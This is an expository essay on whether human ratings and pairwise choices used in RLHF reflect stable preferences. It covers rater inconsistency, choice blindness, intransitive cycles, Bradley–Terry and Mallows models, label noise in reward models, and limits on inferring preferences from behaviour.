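Someone might choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes them as cases where people choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. If the reversal is systematic, more data will raise the probability that A has the higher reward in a model fitted to the choices, but lower it in a model fitted to the ratings.

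The same paper looks for instability in two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored an identical exchange, in which the chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms raters scored how harmful various requests were. In 281 cases, one person had rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, and in 16.7% of these cases the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

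The researchers distinguish people who construct a preference on the spot from people who have none and answer only because the form requires it. They attribute the ratings of the greeting to the second group. But people's use of a rating scale can also shift between occasions, so these results are weaker evidence about pairwise choices than about grades.

Instability would tend to average out if it were only random noise, but in PluriHarms it was linked to lower harm scores. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this link may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

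Order effects on pairwise choices are easier to test. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second of two randomly ordered answers almost exactly 50% of the time, while three AI judges favoured the second answer, one of them in over 60% of cases. The human figure shows no overall lean, but half the people could favour the first answer and half the second. Repeating pairs with the order swapped would reveal this. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did see pairs again in reverse order, but they judged how similar the two answers were, not which they preferred. They gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question.

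The rater's condition may also influence the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checks for labels that shift with the rater's state during the work, and warns that a reward model could learn these shifts.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

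Missing the swap does not establish that a participant lacked a stable preference. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so a participant could miss the swap through poor memory and still make the same choice again. Some explanations also referred to details of the answer the person had originally chosen. The result shows that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor way to check the recorded choices. Repeating the comparison tests more directly whether the preference was stable.

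### How common are cycles?

Suppose gamble A offers a 30% chance of $50, B a 35% chance of $45 and C a 40% chance of $40. Someone who ignores differences of 5 percentage points and picks the larger prize will choose A over B and B over C. But a difference of 10 points may be large enough to matter, in which case the same person will choose C over A. The person can follow this simple rule without error, yet no assignment of one reward value to each gamble reproduces all three choices.

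The psychologist Amos Tversky claimed in 1969 that some people choose in cycles among specially constructed gambles. He used repeated choices to estimate how often a person preferred each gamble, and looked for cycles in which each choice was more likely than not. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that his conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order.

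A person's average choices can also form a cycle if their ranking changes between occasions. Suppose someone ranks three options A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A each two-thirds of the time, although their preferences are not cyclic on any occasion. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies using models that let rankings vary in this way, and found many of the results consistent with transitive preferences.

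Such mixtures can't explain every cycle. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices A over B, B over C and C over A, so in a mixture of rankings their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. If someone made each choice 75% of the time, the total would be 2.25, and changing between rankings could not be the whole explanation.

Later studies disagree about how often cycles occur. *Risky decision making* reports that several attempts to repeat Tversky's study did not reproduce his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a model of how people compare chances and prizes to six replications, and found that many individuals had predictable cycles in their more likely choices. Such cycles alone can't rule out a mixture of rankings. But *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who used a different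 set of gambles and concluded that the cycles reflected real preferences and not noise. There is good evidence that cycles are not the norm, but it doesn't rule out that some of them reflect what a person prefers.

Cycles in ordinary comparison data are common and much less informative. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (*A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Nontransitive Pair Comparison Data*, 2019) asked 46 listeners which of two electronic sounds better suggested human movement. Each listener judged 30 of the 66 possible pairs of 12 sounds. The answers of 37 listeners (80%) contained a cycle.

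Ordinary variation in how a listener judges close sounds could account for this result. Thirty random pairs among 12 sounds contain about 20 groups of three in which a listener has judged every pair. If each group had an 8% chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, about 80% of listeners would have at least one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three items spaced 1 unit apart form a cycle 13% of the time.

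### What the models do with instability

Suppose a rater compares each pair among A, B and C 100 times, and always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Each item wins 100 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry posterior depends only on how often each item won and how often the rater compared each pair, so it is the same as for a rater who chose each item half the time in every pair. With a flat prior, the posterior mean of every reward gap is 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. With 10,000 comparisons per pair, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.016. More comparisons therefore concentrate the posterior around equal rewards, and the model predicts a 50% probability for choices that the rater makes every time.

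Crispino and colleagues use a different model, which assumes that each rater has a complete ranking of the items. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, developed its basic form. The probability of a personal ranking q is

P(q) ∝ exp(−(α/n) × distance between q and the consensus ranking),

where n is the number of items and a larger α means that people's rankings are more alike. The distance could be the number of pairs that the two rankings put in different orders.

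The 2019 model adds mistakes in reporting. In one version, each answer contradicts the rater's ranking with the same probability θ, which must be below one half. In the other, mistakes are more likely between items that are close in the ranking. The program draws samples of the rankings and the mistake rate from their joint posterior, and an extension allows several groups of raters with different consensus rankings. For a single rater with θ fixed and no prior preference among rankings, the posterior is

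P(q | choices) ∝ θ^m (1 − θ)^(n_s − m),

where m is the number of the rater's answers that contradict q and n_s is their total number of answers.

In the perfect cycle, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each imply 100 mistakes in 300 comparisons, and the other three rankings imply 200. The posterior is therefore split equally between ABC, BCA and CAB. Because it assigns probability only to rankings, it can't show that the rater has no ranking.

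Suppose the rater now chooses C over A only 80 times out of 100, with the other answers unchanged. The ranking ABC requires 80 mistakes, while BCA and CAB each require 120. Even after allowing for uncertainty about θ, the odds favour ABC over either alternative by more than a billion to one. The model therefore assigns a probability of almost 1 to the rater preferring A to C, although the rater chose C in four out of five comparisons between them.

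Models with changing rewards deal with a different kind of instability. Vitelli and colleagues mention a 2012 model by Caron and Teh in which preferences depend on time. In a simple version, the reward gap changes by a random amount each day with standard deviation s. If the variance of today's estimate is v, the variance after t days without new comparisons is

v + s²t.

If today's standard deviation is 0.2 and s is 0.1, the standard deviation after 30 days is 0.58. The posterior widens as old answers become less relevant, as it should if people change their minds.

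The posterior can also widen because the wording of the questions changed, even if the rewards didn't. If an analyst uses one wording on Monday and another on Tuesday, a wording effect will look like a change in the rewards. If both wordings appear every day and the analyst doesn't record which one each question used, the effect won't show up as a change over time. Suppose a rater chooses A 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other. If the analyst uses both equally often, A wins 60% of comparisons and the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.41. If three-quarters of the questions use the first wording, A wins 75% and the gap is 1.10. More data narrow the posterior around a value that depends on how often the analyst used each wording.

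*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* grants that richer models could include such effects, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts can reasonably count as having a weak preference for it. Its objection is that extra noise parameters don't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response to the wording. If the wording was recorded, an analyst can estimate a separate gap for each version and check whether the gaps agree. But even consistent answers might not measure the intended quality. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both could still answer consistently whenever a question is repeated.

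A reward model's accuracy is a poor way to detect problems like these. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels used to train two reward models. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the smaller model's labels were wrong, and 33% of the larger model's. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time, randomly reversing 30% of the labels lowers that to 60%. A still ranks higher, but the best-fitting reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.41, so a test that checks only the order will miss most of the damage.

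When Wu instead reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, hardly any useful signal remained. Unstable raters would probably do less harm, since they would reverse only some of the close pairs.

### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from errors?

Any model that calls some choices mistakes needs a standard for what the person really wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't supply this standard, even with unlimited data:

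1. Behaviour results from a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors.
2. An observer sees only the behaviour. To remove the problem of limited data, let the observer know exactly what the person would do in every situation.
3. Every reward function is compatible with that behaviour. One can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed actions anyway.
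4. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. If simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program, no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour it reproduces, and some absurd explanations come close to this minimum.
5. A sensible account of the person's wants and biases is more complex, because it contains judgements about rationality that the behaviour doesn't determine.

The absurd explanations in step 4 are easy to construct. One gives the person no preferences and a planner that lists their actions. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and makes them perfectly rational. A third reverses both the reward and the planner, so the person wants the opposite of what they do and always fails to get it.

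Armstrong and Mindermann prove step 3 in one line. Step 4 requires a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They support step 5 with examples instead of a proof, so someone could reject it. Even then, reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the length of any explanation, including a sensible one, so favoring simpler explanations still doesn't determine whether people want what they choose or its opposite. BoRaEM has the same ambiguity, and starting its βs at positive values amounts to assuming that most people choose what they prefer.

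Their example of a poker player shows how this could matter. Alice may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to attract him. She stays in the hand if she wants money and judges from the cards that she will win, but also if she wants Bob to win and judges from his confident manner that he will. The same decision is therefore consistent with opposite preferences. Observing her in more situations would help in practice, but only because an observer already assumes something about how people reason.

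Armstrong and Mindermann hope that preferences can still be learned with a few "normative assumptions" about what people want and how they make mistakes, and point out that people already share such assumptions when they judge one another. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) takes this approach, estimating preferences, false beliefs and biases together from simulated movements through a simple grid. When the behaviour fits several explanations, the posterior includes them all, so it is wider than it would be under an assumption of near-perfect rationality. However, it can only include explanations that the researchers built into the model.

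The assumptions also need not be exactly right. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that even approximate models of people's biases led to better inferences than assuming random error around rational choices. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give conditions under which a small error in the model of behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. But they also prove that when actions vary continuously, a tiny bias constructed at exactly the observed actions can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They regard this as unlikely in practice, and the construction does not carry over directly to choices between two items.

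Their positive result concerns models in which the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. The average squared error in those parameters is then at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the model would predict from the true reward.

Suppose the reward gap between two items lies between −2 and 2, and the analyst assumes β = 1 but the rater has β = 0.9. Then c is about 0.1 and, if the true gap is 1, D is about 0.001. The bound on the squared error is 0.02, so the error is at most 0.14. The actual error is 0.1, because the analyst would estimate a gap of 0.9. If the gap could be as large as 10, c would be below 0.0001 and the bound would be too loose to use. Some common errors also violate the condition. For example, a rater who guesses 10%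 of the time satisfies it only while the gap is smaller than about 1.5.

Hong and colleagues assume that a true reward exists and that the data would determine it if the model of behaviour were correct. Their result shows what an analyst gains from a roughly correct assumption about errors. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because calculating D requires knowing the true reward, which behaviour alone does not reveal.

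That assumption is more modest for some questions than for others. It is reasonable to assume that people choosing between two soups usually pick the one they prefer and would correct an accidental choice if asked. For a contested question, such as whether a chatbot's answer is politically neutral, asking people to correct themselves may not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some people change their view of what is rational after hearing an argument. In such cases, the analyst has to decide which answer counts as the correction.
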